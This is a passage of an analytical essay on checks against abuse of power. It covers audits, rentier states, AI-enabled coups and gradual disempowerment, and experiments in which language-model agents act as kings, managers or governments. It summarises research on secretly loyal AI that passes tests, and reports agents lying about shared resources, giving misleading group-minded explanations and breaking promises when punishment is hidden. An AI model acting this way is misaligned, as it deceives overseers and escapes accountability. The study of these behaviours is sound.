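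Some of that support comes from studies of local governments, which can more easily isolate the effect of a government's source of money. In Brazil, federal grants to municipalities jump when the population passes certain thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compared municipalities on either side of these thresholds, using reports from the audit lottery to measure corruption. Larger grants led to more corruption, but a bigger budget also leaves more to steal, whatever its source. *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne, 2017) addressed this problem by comparing different kinds of revenue. Brazilian municipalities improved their school facilities when they raised more from local taxes, but not when they received more in grants.

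Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, found that trying to collect taxes made people demand a say in government. In a large Congolese city where almost nobody paid property tax, the government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Only about 12% of owners there paid, but residents became 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a rise of nearly a third.

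These studies suggest that taxation gives citizens a reason and a means to hold governments to account. They do not support the stronger idea that rulers with other income will let their people starve. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are far richer than most countries and subsidise their citizens heavily. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. It did not depend on its citizens' taxes, but it still depended on them not to revolt and on soldiers to obey orders if they did.

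### Soldiers and officials that cannot refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow to take power. Officers of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Its leaders had the formal authority to give the order but depended on other people to carry it out.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, but would not if AI that followed their commands could perform the key functions of the state. In the dockers' story, the foreign company freed the ruler from needing one group, but she still needed all the others. AI that could fight, administer and produce would give her an alternative to soldiers, officials and workers at the same time. In selectorate theory's terms, her winning coalition could shrink to the few people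 who control the machines.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how someone might exploit this. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could instead give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they would pass the army's tests but later serve the insider. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems and outmanoeuvre opponents. None of these plans would require persuading thousands of people to join in or look away, which is where many plots fail.

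In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Firms replace staff with cheaper AI just to keep up with competitors. As more firms do so, governments collect less of their revenue from wages and more from the owners of AI. Governments also replace officials and soldiers with machines that do the work better. Citizens may still vote, but the state no longer needs their labour or their taxes, so it has less reason to serve them and is more able to ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, but they offer the comparison as an analogy and do not test it.

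The analogy probably understates the danger in one respect, because oil money can pay soldiers but AI could replace them. It may overstate the danger in another, because if AI made an economy enormously productive, a ruler could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to herself. But that would depend on her goodwill, and the other restraints exist so that people don't have to rely on it.

The argument also rests on a claim about history. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud attributes the spread of democracy to competition rather than moral progress. He says countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* similarly traces citizens' influence to an industrial economy that needed their work and taxes and was vulnerable to their strikes.

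If this is right, democracy could weaken once it stops being useful to states. But history only partly supports the argument. The Soviet Union educated its people and built a vast army and heavy industry without allowing free elections, and India became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers. People seem to have gained bargaining power from being needed, but they could not always use it, and some countries adopted democracy for other reasons.

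### Would people resist before it was too late?

Jedlička (2026), the most detailed critic of Kulveit and colleagues so far, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they treat people as bystanders, describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the resistance that each step would provoke. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers smashed power looms and farm labourers smashed threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

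Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's employment protections might soften the shock, and the Chinese state could control both the technology and public discussion of it. Within a country, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry might defend it against those it has displaced. Jedlička therefore thinks a variety of outcomes, some violent, is more likely than a single worldwide slide into powerlessness.

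This correction is fair, but resistance also has to work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them. Versteeg and colleagues found that, among the popular movements that stopped presidents from outstaying their term limits, the most effective included unions and businesses, whose cooperation a government would miss. People who have already lost their jobs to machines cannot threaten to stop working, and a ruler with automated police need not worry that officers will side with the crowd. Jedlička's mechanisms are therefore most likely to matter early, while replacing people is still costly. He suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could provoke an upheaval before the technology arrives. This is possible, but he supports it with historical parallels and offers no way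 to estimate how likely it is.

*Position* also stresses that governments should introduce a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI systems process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could replace lost income tax and pay for support. But if governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need, a government funded by token taxes would neglect its citizens too, and would depend more on the companies that pay the tax. Citizens would need some other control over the money, such as a legal right to a share of it that politicians could not easily repeal.

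Another reply is that the machines might not obey. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition could lead people to lose influence, but argues that this would still depend on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users did not intend. On this view, AI that deliberately seeks power is the more serious threat. This seems too reassuring about AI that does what its owners want, because a dictator's perfectly obedient army would be well aligned with the dictator.

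Misalignment could still deter an ambitious ruler. In the online discussion of the coups report, one commenter observes that anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust it not to keep that power for itself, and could not easily use people to control it. Emerson's equation leads to the same conclusion, since a ruler who replaces her army with machines depends on the machines. She would also depend on whoever maintains them and supplies their chips and electricity. A fast mind that ruled in its own right would also need hardware, electricity and permission to run. But these suppliers might be a handful of companies, which a ruler can satisfy without providing anything for the public.

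Some proposals try to restore the older kind of dependence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and governments to buy military AI from several developers so that no single group can corrupt all of it. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warns that gradual concentration of power may be as dangerous as a coup and supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature with that access would have some means of resisting a president who also had it.

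In Moscow in 1991, officers refused the coup plotters' orders. A machine that refuses unlawful orders could provide the same check more reliably, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But a ruler who controls how the machines are trained might remove the refusal, while the plotters had no way to change their officers' minds overnight. The machines would therefore restrain her only if the people who train them could refuse her orders.

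## Do checks change the person or only the conduct that is watched?

A licensing official who stops taking bribes because an auditor is coming may start again once the auditor leaves, though he may not if months of honest work have changed how he feels about bribery.

The difference matters because checks rarely cover everything. Suppose the official would take 200 bribes a year if left alone, and auditors examine one month's cases. If he knows which month and behaves only then, the audit prevents about 17 bribes and leaves 183. If the audit also made him less willing to take bribes, so that he took half as many in the other eleven months, it would prevent more than 100.

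Keeping the month of an inspection secret helps, because an official then has to behave as though it could be any month. But people in power often learn where inspectors don't look. In the Javanese villages Olken studied, officials expecting an audit may have switched from theft to nepotism, which the auditors did not check.

The clearest test would be to impose a check, then remove it and see what people do next. Researchers have rarely done this with people in power, so most of the evidence is indirect.

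### Ten rounds of candour or flattery

Leaders in Rus's interview experiment divided their points only once. In *Speaking truth to power*, Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2015) had leaders divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. Each leader kept as many as they liked and three subordinates split the rest, so an equal share was 25. After each round, the leader saw the subordinates' average rating of the split's fairness, from 1 to 5.

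The subordinates were in fact a computer program. It gave some leaders candid ratings, which were generally low if the leader had kept more than an equal share and high otherwise. It gave the rest favourable ratings whatever they did. The ratings carried no penalty, the subordinates had to accept the split, and the leaders believed everyone was anonymous.

The first study analysed 74 members of the public, who could earn up to £10 extra. The second analysed 106 undergraduates, who played for up to 4% on their course grade.

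| Study | Ratings | Average points kept per round | Average rise from one round to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Candid | 43 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Public | Always favourable | 53.5 | 1.8 |
| Students | Candid | 43 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Students | Always favourable | 64 | 2.2 |

Under constant praise, the rise was about 17 points over the game in the first study and 20 in the second. Under candid ratings it was only 5 or 6 points and narrowly missed statistical significance both times, so candour slowed the rise but may not have stopped it. Leaders who received candid ratings still kept far more than an equal share. Because no group played without ratings, the experiments cannot show how much of the gap came from criticism restraining leaders and how much from flattery emboldening them.

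The candid ratings also seemed to affect how much leaders kept in the next round. In the first study, leaders kept an average of 32 points after an unfavourable rating and 52 after a favourable one. Oc and colleagues attribute this to moral licensing, the idea that people who feel they have proved their decency then allow themselves to behave worse. If they are right, even deserved praise can lead a leader to take more.

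This part of the result is less secure than the comparison between the two groups. The candid ratings depended on what the leader had just taken, so a leader who planned to alternate between generous and greedy rounds would have produced the same pattern without caring about the ratings. The wider evidence for moral licensing is also disputed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) reanalysed those studies and concluded that the true average could be much smaller, or zero.

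### Guilt, or wanting to look fair?

In the second study, leaders also reported how guilty they felt after seeing each rating and before making the next split. Leaders with worse ratings felt guiltier, and guiltier leaders then took less. Guilt might restrain someone even when nobody is giving ratings, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the link between ratings and the next decision. The researchers also measured guilt without trying to change it, so it may not have caused the restraint.

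Oc and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders may have only wanted others to see them as fair. They cite an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, in which people could divide $10 with a stranger or quietly leave with $9. Someone who cared only about money would have kept all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have a share would have divided it. Yet a substantial number left, apparently so that the stranger would never learn there was money to share. Almost nobody left when the stranger would not find out either way.

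The researchers could have separated guilt from concern for appearances by stopping the ratings after the tenth round and continuing the game. Leaders whose consciences had changed would be expected to keep holding back. But each leader played only one session.

The program also gave franker feedback than many real employees would, since it had no job to lose. Oc and colleagues suggest making feedback anonymous or passing it through an intermediary. Their candid subordinates also all agreed, whereas a real critic may be alone. *Head Above the Parapet* (2019) examines how lone dissenters influence what their group receives and what they lose by speaking up.

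### Mayors after a clean report

Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, looked for lasting change among mayors in Puerto Rico, who face no term limits. The island's comptroller audits municipalities in an order fixed in the 1950s, so whether a report comes out shortly before or after an election depends mainly on the schedule.

Corruption was considerably lower in municipalities where the audit report came out before the election. In an early draft, which used audits from 1987 to 2005, Bobonis and colleagues counted about 0.8 corrupt acts per report in those municipalities and 2.2 in the others. By the next round of audits, the figures were about 1.3 and 1.6, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Yet mayors in the first group of municipalities were more likely to win re-election later.

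Bobonis and colleagues explain this with a model in which a clean report improves a mayor's reputation. She can then steal more before voters would prefer an unknown challenger, and she uses some of that leeway. This resembles moral licensing, except that her good record earns leniency from voters instead of from herself. The researchers conclude that audits help voters choose politicians who are "responsive but corruptible".

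The study follows municipalities, though, and some had a new mayor by the next audit. Every municipality was audited, so the study compares well-timed audits with badly timed ones and cannot show whether being audited at all has a lasting effect. That may be why the result differs so much from Brazil's, where Avis and colleagues found 8% less corruption in places with a past audit. The early Puerto Rican estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a lasting reduction of that size.

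Even in Brazil, the audited mayors may not have become more honest. They may only have come to expect another audit. Puerto Rican mayors had less to learn from an audit about when the next would come, because the order of audits was fixed in advance.

A later study of the same programme, *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance* (Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao, 2023), found that audits can make officials in neighbouring municipalities behave worse. When two-thirds of a municipality's neighbours had well-timed audits, its own reported corruption was about 10% higher, and corruption attributed to mayors and vice-mayors who had served more than one term was 51% higher.

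Their explanation is that mayors care about their standing among other mayors. Where most officials are corrupt, as in Puerto Rico, an honest one earns special credit. If audits clean up the surrounding towns, honesty earns less credit, so some mayors stop bothering to be honest. Long-serving mayors would respond most because audits affect their chances of re-election less, so their restraint depends more on their reputation among peers.

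Nobody measured how much these mayors cared about their peers, and in Brazil corruption was lower where neighbours had been audited. But if the explanation is right, some of the honesty that voters and auditors had not enforced was still meant for others to see.

### When a check signals distrust

A check could also change people for the worse, if someone who would have behaved well resents the suspicion. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-player game. The agent started with 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the principal received two points for each one given up. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a minimum contribution or leave the agent free to choose.

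When the principal could require agents to give at least 10 points, agents gave about 23 on average if the principal left them free and about 17.5 if the principal imposed the requirement. Many of them took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control would always have benefited the principal.

The rule does not cover anything an agent gives above the minimum. In this game, imposing the minimum made selfish agents give more but made many willing agents give less, and the second effect was larger.

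Later experiments found the same reaction, but it usually did less harm. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the game with 476 students in four samples. Control again reduced what some agents gave willingly, but this loss was usually no larger than the extra amount it forced selfish agents to give. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did no harm when both players had agreed to it. In another replication, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

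These exceptions matter for public office. A principal who singles out one agent for control expresses an opinion of that agent, but a mayor has little reason to take an audit personally when the law sends auditors to every mayor. Resentment is therefore a better argument against targeted suspicion than against routine inspection. The experiments also involved brief dealings between strangers, so they cannot show whether people get used to control or resent it more over the years.

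### Good behaviour when nobody can punish

Parking fines in New York once provided something close to the missing test. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore the city's fines because they had legal immunity. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) found that diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption had run up far more unpaid tickets than other diplomats, and that those from Norway and Sweden had none.

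The Scandinavians may have brought habits formed under honest institutions to a place where nobody enforced the rules. But their governments may also have chosen unusually honest people as diplomats, or embarrassed anyone who ran up fines. The study cannot separate these explanations.

In 2002, New York City gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid parking tickets fell by almost 98%. The threat changed the diplomats' conduct, but it is hard to believe that so many of them became more conscientious at once.

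Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create habits of cooperation in the laboratory. Some participants played a series of games that rewarded cooperation because they were likely to meet the same partner again. Others played games that rewarded selfishness because their partner would probably soon change. Everyone then made one-off decisions about sharing money with strangers, where generosity brought no reward. Participants who had played the games that rewarded cooperation were more generous.

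This is the best evidence here that incentives can influence behaviour after they end. But the researchers tested the habits only minutes after they formed, and none of the participants had spent years in charge of other people.

### Does long tenure change character?

If checks can build good habits, years of power with few checks might wear them away. The best-known version of this idea is in *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), where David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a personality disorder in people who did not have one before. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, recklessness and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis required at least three, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome.

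Owen and Davidson applied these criteria to American presidents and British prime ministers since 1908. They identified the syndrome in George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. In their account, it becomes more likely the longer leaders hold power and the fewer constraints they face, and usually fades after they leave office.

The evidence for this is weak. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and other public accounts, whose writers often knew how a leader's career had ended. They did not examine the leaders, have independent judges score them without knowing the theory, or compare them with similar people who never gained power. Owen had also been a political rival of some of the people he assessed. The cases don't fit the claim about tenure neatly either. Chamberlain qualified after three years as prime minister, while Franklin Roosevelt,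 who was president for twelve, did not.

In *Linguistic Biomarkers of Hubris Syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues looked for more objective signs of the syndrome in the speech of Thatcher, Blair and John Major. Major did not meet the criteria for it. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on. But throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did, which suggests that this difference was there from the start. A study of only three people cannot separate the effects of power from those of personality, age or the events each leader faced.

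There is better evidence that conduct gets worse with tenure. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) compared Italian municipalities where the mayor had narrowly won another term with ones where the mayor had narrowly lost. Longer tenure led to fewer bidders for public contracts, smaller savings for the municipality and more repeat business for the same firms. But these mayors may not have changed as people, because a mayor who was always willing to do favours may need several years to find firms she can trust to return them.

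If long tenure in office mainly builds corrupt relationships, moving officials between towns could help as much as removing them from power. But if tenure changes their character, they would take the problem with them.

Laboratory studies of power usually last minutes or hours, and studies of office-holders cover years or, at most, a few decades. Dynasties and churches have held power for centuries, but the people who ran them died and were replaced. A mind that thought 100 times as fast as a person would experience a century in one calendar year, and nobody has observed what holding power for that long does to a humanlike mind.

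## Do AI agents placed in positions of authority respond to the same checks?

Few rulers would let researchers suspend their courts to study the effect, but researchers can run similar experiments with language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from a vast amount of human writing. They can make one model the manager or king of a simulated group, then run the same reign from the beginning with and without a particular check.

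A language model has learned from many accounts of bosses, bribes and elections, so it may respond to a check much as the people in those accounts did. That makes these simulations partial evidence about humanlike minds. But the models are playing roles, and researchers set their goals in written instructions. If an agent is told to maximise its earnings, a simulation can show how it follows that instruction under different rules, but not whether it would have been greedy without it. Developers have also released stronger models than any used in these tests, so the figures describe older systems.

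### Kings and a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment in which four people share $120. Three "peasants" each take up to $30 without seeing what the others take. The "king" then sees their choices and can take as much of the remainder as he likes. Each player earns

z/3 + R/4

where z is the amount that player takes and R is what everyone leaves behind. Each dollar the king takes earns him about 33 cents and costs him 25, so a selfish king who plays once should take everything.

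Borah's agents played for up to 12 rounds. The money left in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, but the game ended if less than $12 remained. A king who took everything would end the game, so even a selfish king had good reason to hold back until the last round.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs per cell. A "boss" also moved last but could take no more than $30.

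| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

As in the Swiss money game, leaders with more discretion took more. With GPT-5 in charge, the pool always lasted under a $30 limit and never lasted without it. The models were probably not just acting out stories about kings, because Borah got nearly the same results from two of them after replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. The problem was not a failure to understand the game either. GPT-4o mini correctly answered every test question about how much an agent could sustainably take, but its pools collapsed within two rounds when it was king.

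In the runs that reached the twelfth and last round with GPT-4o or o3 as king, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The agents knew how many rounds remained, so this is a small-scale version of the final-term problem. Nine of the ten explanations that Borah sampled from GPT-4o kings in this game gave group-minded reasons, so an overseer who relied on such explanations might have had little warning that the king would take so much at the end.

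Kings did more damage when they also controlled information. In another version, only the king knew the size of the pool and announced a figure before the peasants chose. Across six models, the kings misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds. Even GPT-4o's pools now lasted in only 60% of runs. This supports the earlier worry about asking those in power to explain themselves when they control the records.

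GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 on average in the first round, close to the $18.16 that human kings took in the original experiment. But the people played only once, while GPT-4o had later rounds to consider and so had more reason to hold back. The similar amounts therefore do not show that it was as generous.

### Promises when punishment is out of sight

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent in a group of five the power to punish. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the agents split it equally. A contributed token returned only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent following its instructions would give nothing unless it expected a reward or punishment.

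The manager could see what each agent had contributed and could spend tokens to fine or reward the others. Agents could also announce in advance how much they would contribute. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than five tokens or a quarter of the promised amount.

When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 broke none of their promises. When only the punished agent knew, they broke 0.6% and 2.6% respectively. When punishment was anonymous, meaning an agent saw that it had lost tokens but not who had taken them, the rates were 2.0% and 4.3%. Qwen Plus broke about 21% of its promises whether punishment was transparent or anonymous.

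The pattern for Claude and Grok fits deterrence theory, because agents that never see anyone punished may conclude that punishment is unlikely. But Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials per setup, fewer in some cases, and gave no estimates of variance. Five games of 20 rounds contain 500 turns, so a rate of 2% means at most ten broken promises. The rates also cover all five agents, so this is mainly a test of whether a group stays honest when punishment is less visible, not of whether managers abuse their power when nobody is watching.

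Seyedin and colleagues also report that Grok contributed in 16% of turns at first, and in all of them once a manager could punish it. However, agents in the groups with a manager could talk to each other, while those in the groups behind the 16% figure could not. In a separate test, where agents could talk but had no manager, Grok contributed in 95% of turns. Qwen contributed in 62% of turns in that test, and in 56% to 76% with a manager. Conversation may therefore explain most of the improvement.

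The case for punishment is stronger in groups that mixed different models. With an elected manager, at least 99% of turns in these groups included a contribution. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture of five models that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mixture that left it out. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. Each comparison rests on only two trials.

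### Elections that removed almost nobody

Every five rounds, the agents in these groups elected a manager. The incumbent defended its record and could vote for itself, and candidates could send private offers to voters. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude. The opposition usually split its votes among several challengers, which let the incumbent win.

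Averaged across the six models, agents gained about 295 tokens each under elected managers and 302 under permanent ones, so there is no sign that having to win votes made managers better. This comparison is better evidence of whether elections worked than the low turnover is, because a manager who behaves well for fear of losing should also keep the job.

Making the manager's job more valuable had a mixed effect. A manager with more to lose has more reason to behave well, but also more reason to buy votes. When Seyedin and colleagues paid the manager five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals, which they had not done before. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to about 24, while GPT-4o made none with or without the extra tokens.

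Some of these "deals" look fairly innocent, though. In one published example, Claude promises to reward agents that cooperate and asks for a vote, as candidates normally do. The researchers had not checked whether people would sort the private messages into the same categories.

Elections helped more when candidates clearly differed. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents share a fishery and elect a leader each cycle. The researchers gave the candidates fixed personalities, from altruistic to competitive. Voters mostly preferred group-minded candidates, and groups with elections survived about 35% longer than groups with a permanent leader.

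This benefit probably came from choosing better leaders, because the prompts fixed the leaders' characters. Much of the benefit of human elections seems to come from the same source. Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader, and a good permanent leader could do even better than elected ones. In one set of tests with GPT-4o, groups lasted an average of 5.8 cycles out of 6 under a permanent group-minded leader, 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader.

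### Three simulated governments

A manager in a five-agent game faces few of the institutions that surround a real official. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated whole governments of 21 to 28 agents, each playing an institution such as the treasury or parliament. They used three designs, which they caution are stylised and do not represent real countries. The "communist" design concentrated power in the executive. The "socialist" design had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a partly planned economy. The "federal" design had separate branches of government, an audit office and independent courts.

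Another AI model read the transcripts and looked for abuses. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it found at least one. "Core corruption" covers direct abuses such as bribery, theft and favouritism, while "any failure" also includes offences such as obstructing an audit.

| Design | GPT-5 mini, any failure | GPT-5 mini, core corruption | Claude Sonnet 4.5, any failure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, core corruption |
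|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist | 88% | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Socialist | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Federal | 75% | 42% | 80% | 60% |

Both models did best under the socialist design. Vedanta and Kumaraguru credit its distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal design had both too, and Claude did worst under it. The designs also differed in their economies and lists of institutions, so nobody can tell which feature helped.

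The federal design also had the most agents, which may have produced longer transcripts and given the judge more chances to find at least one abuse. The number of agents cannot be the whole explanation, because the socialist design had more agents than the communist one but lower rates. Each cell contains only 8 to 12 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 80% is 44% to 98%.

The judge agreed reasonably well with human readers on a sample of 200 passages. But one bribery example in its scoring guide describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, so the judge may have counted some of the agents' reports of corruption in their imaginary country as well as the agents' own corrupt acts.

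Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure. Their evidence for this exception is a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which showed severe core corruption in every run under all three designs. Yet this model was small, and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had far lower rates.

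The pattern doesn't hold consistently within the Qwen family either. Rates generally rose from the 0.8-billion-parameter version to the 4-billion one, but the 9-billion version never scored worse than the 4-billion one and sometimes scored better. Under the socialist design, for example, severe core corruption fell from 100% of runs to 50%. Perhaps the smaller models were bad at following the rules of their offices, rather than too capable to be bound by them.

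The article also states that simple safeguards reduced the risk in some settings. It gives no results to support this, and its table of safeguard tests lists every test as not run.

### Loopholes and votes

Rules can also fail because a power-holder finds a way around them. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues simulated a profit-maximising company and three workers who wanted better pay and conditions. When a new law stopped one form of exploitation, the company agent switched to another that was still legal. The workers still ended up better off on average in a town that could make new laws than in one with no law.

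Corrupt courts removed much of that protection. The researchers gave every ruling or new law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Workers then sued about half as often, while the company's lawsuits rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.3. A court that the powerful control can be used against the people it should protect. However, each setting had only six runs, and the researchers had told the company agent to pursue profit.

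Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make their own rules. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. They could propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and enact them by majority vote. The laws could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Rehm ran each version 40 times and counted a run as a success if it reached the end without anyone starving, even if the group had expelled someone.

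| Conditions | Success without self-government | Success with self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough fish | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised success by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Under fatal scarcity, the lake could feed only four agents, so the group had to shrink or find other resources. Agents often proposed laws to expel members but nearly always voted them down.

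Rehm then tried letting a single agent enact laws without a vote, which raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the group a well-stocked treasury and giving the agents more time to reason each raised it to 27.5%, so concentrating power was less promising than either. The treasury also let most of the successful groups keep all five members.

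The votes were also a poor safeguard against harmful laws. Rehm asked agents to vote on slightly different versions of a law that expelled a member. Only 8% of votes favoured it when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Agents often recognised the danger, and they mentioned the expulsion themselves in two-thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version with the usual summary. If human voters reacted the same way, a ruler could win support for a dangerous power by delaying its first use.

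Voters responded more to a procedural objection than to information about harm. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when they were told that an expulsion required evidence and a prior warning, which this law did not provide, and by 10 points when they were told that the expelled agent would die.

### How far can a model stand in for an official?

Agents can reach the same average result as people for different reasons. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a game where pairs decided how much danger to accept for food. Partners in both groups moved towards each other's preferences, but people responded to their partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable response to it.

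The agents' judgments about who deserved credit or blame also had little connection to how far they would compromise, although the two were linked among people. If this holds more widely, asking an agent to account for a decision may reveal less about its future conduct than asking a person would. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

A check that works for the wrong reason may stop working when conditions change, and the simulations seldom show why an agent behaved well. In another part of *Law in Silico*, simulated people stopped committing crimes altogether once their instructions described serious consequences as likely. Real criminals are not so easily deterred, so the models may have been applying a textbook idea of deterrence.

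A few words can also change an agent's apparent character. Under fatal scarcity, Rehm's agents voted for their own expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question the robustness of earlier findings on how AI agents with assigned personalities divide money. They propose repeating such tests with neutral changes of wording. Borah made a check of this kind by switching to neutral names, but only on two models.

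Unlike human office-holders, who have ambitions, debts and friends and can go to prison, these agents had only the history the simulation gave them, and most of their penalties were lost tokens or fish. Developers also train commercial models to be helpful and honest, so some of the agents' good behaviour may come from that training rather than from the checks. A whole brain emulation would bring its own motives to the job, as a person does, so evidence from human officials may be the better guide to how it would respond.

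The simulations also leave out differences in speed. The agents took turns, so no king or manager could make a hundred decisions while its overseers made one.

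## What happens to each check when the power-holder thinks faster than its overseers?

If an auditor writes to a mayor on Monday to announce a visit on Friday, the mayor has four days to prepare. A mind that thought a thousand times as fast could do about eleven years' worth of thinking in that time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, because it can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom writes, the mind could watch it fall for several hours. (From a metre up, the fall would actually seem to take about 75 minutes.)

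Bostrom's simplest example of a faster mind is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain in detail and building a software model from the scan (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Whole Brain Emulation*). Unlike a simulation, which reproduces only outward results, an emulation also reproduces the internal processes behind them.

Nobody has emulated even a fly, as Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. Scientists can map every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons, but according to the University of Warwick, a similar map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons is far beyond what is currently feasible. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect a human emulation in perhaps a few decades. Developers might build other minds with humanlike motives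 sooner, and the same arithmetic would apply to them.

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of hours of thinking a mind does for each hour that passes for its overseers. Subjective time, the time the fast mind experiences, equals calendar time multiplied by k. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a "kilo-em" is an emulation with k = 1,000, while a "milli-em" runs at a thousandth of human speed. The value of k depends on the hardware and on how much someone will pay to run it.

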